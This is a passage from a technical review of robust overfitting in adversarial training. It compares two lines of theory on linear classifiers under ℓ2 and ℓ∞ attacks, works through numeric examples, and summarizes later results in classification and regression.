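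The experiments use 50 training points with 10 percent label noise and a μ with equal entries. When ‖μ‖₂ equals p^0.3 or p^0.4, clean and adversarial error fall toward 10 percent as the number of features p grows. When ‖μ‖₂ equals p^0.2, both errors fall and then rise. The pattern is the same for ℓ2 attacks with δ = 0.1 and ℓ∞ attacks with δ = 0.01, and the training error is zero in every case.

The theorem is little help in deciding when to stop training. Its bound after t steps contains an extra term of order ‖μ‖₂ log n/log t. For 50 points, 10,000 features and ‖μ‖₂ = 10, that term becomes smaller than the signal term only after about 10¹⁷ steps, even if all the constants equal 1. The upper bound falls as t grows, but an earlier classifier could still have been better.

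### What explains the opposite conclusions

| | Donhauser and colleagues (classification) | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | none needed | a small fraction |
| Class separation | one cluster cut through the middle | two clusters that move apart as p grows |
| True weights | one nonzero entry | any μ that is long enough; dense in the experiments |
| Attack norm | ℓ∞ | ℓq with finite q; ℓ∞ only in experiments |
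| Budget | 0.05 or 0.1 in the main experiments, δ₀/√p in the theorem | bounded, and small relative to the separation |
| Features | p/n fixed | p at least of order n² log n |
| Standard of comparison | the best ridge penalty | the noise level η |

Label noise can't explain why the results differ, because Chen and colleagues' favorable result allows it. How far apart the classes are relative to the attack budget matters most. In Chen and colleagues' model, a typical new point lies so far from the boundary that a bounded attack can't push it across, so regularization can improve almost nothing. Donhauser and colleagues, by contrast, use a single cluster with many points right at the boundary.

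The two-cluster model shows why the budget matters. For every ℓ2 budget below γ, adversarial training converges to the maximum ℓ2-margin direction. One example has 50 training points, five of them mislabelled, with 10,000 features, standard normal noise and ‖μ‖₂ = 10. Treating the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular gives the direction explicitly, and each mislabelled point counts about 1.7 times as much as a correctly labelled one. Every training point is then about 16 from the boundary, but a correctly labelled new point is only about 4.2 away on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

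After the first step of gradient descent from zero, the weight vector points in a different direction, that of the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels. New points are then about 4.9 from the boundary. The table gives the share of correctly labelled new points that an ℓ2 attacker can push to the wrong side.

| δ | After the first step | At the limit of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.06% |
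| 2 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% |
| 4 | 18% | 40% |

Both classifiers fit every perturbed training point at all four budgets, so we can't tell from training accuracy which one generalizes better. The difference in generalization is negligible next to the 10 percent label noise at δ = 1, but severe at δ = 3. Robust overfitting therefore occurs in this model too, but it disappears under Chen and colleagues' assumption that the clusters move apart while the budget stays fixed. If all 50 labels were correct, the two directions would coincide, which is consistent with Donhauser and colleagues' finding of almost no overfitting under ℓ2 attacks.

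Sparsity and the attack norm explain why the result of Donhauser and colleagues does not require label noise. With p features, an ℓ∞ attack of size δ can lower the score of a unit-length weight vector by up to δ√p. For δ = 0.1 and 8,000 features, that is 8.9 standard deviations of a dense classifier's score, but a classifier that used only the first feature would lose nothing. Any weight that training moves to irrelevant features therefore makes the classifier much more vulnerable to attack. In an ℓ∞ version of the two-cluster example, with δ = 0.01 and 10,000 features, the score of a unit-length classifier can fall by at most 1.

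Part of the gap may also come from the optimizer. Gradient descent keeps the ℓ2 norm small, but the bounds of Tsilivis and colleagues favor the ℓ1 norm when the true weights are sparse and the inputs are dense.

### Later results

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended either the favorable or the unfavorable results. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) prove in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* that maximum-margin classifiers overfit benignly under much wider conditions than earlier work had established, including with noisy labels. They study clean training, but ℓ2 adversarial training with δ < γ selects the same direction, so such guarantees also apply to its clean error. They do not apply to its adversarial error, as the example with δ = 3 shows. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends the favorable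 results to vision transformers, and describes an earlier extension to two-layer networks in which adversarial training also achieves near-optimal robust error.

Hou and colleagues show that training can hurt generalization before it reaches its limit. For gradient descent with very small steps on a wide network in the neural tangent kernel regime, they prove a lower bound on the adversarial risk that holds for every training time beyond n^(1 + 6/p). The bound diverges as n grows with the input dimension p held fixed.

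In regression, avoiding interpolation can mean making the weights larger. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study noiseless data with one strong feature of variance v and p irrelevant features of variance 1. The irrelevant parts of the training inputs are mutually perpendicular, and every training response is 1. The interpolator gives the strong feature too little weight because the irrelevant features account for much of each training response. The most accurate weight vector formed by combining the training inputs has larger weights than the interpolator, and its predictions overshoot the training responses.

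With v = 100, p = 50,000 and 500 training points, their formulas give the interpolator a clean risk of 0.25, where always predicting zero gives 1. The best combination has a clean risk of 0.01, though it predicts 1.98 on every training point. It also puts about twice as much weight as the interpolator on the irrelevant features, which an attacker can exploit without changing the true response. Under an ℓ2 attack of size 1 on those features, its risk is still lower than the interpolator's, at 0.04 against 0.30. At size 10, which is less than 5 percent of the typical input length, its risk is higher, at 1.15 against 0.90.
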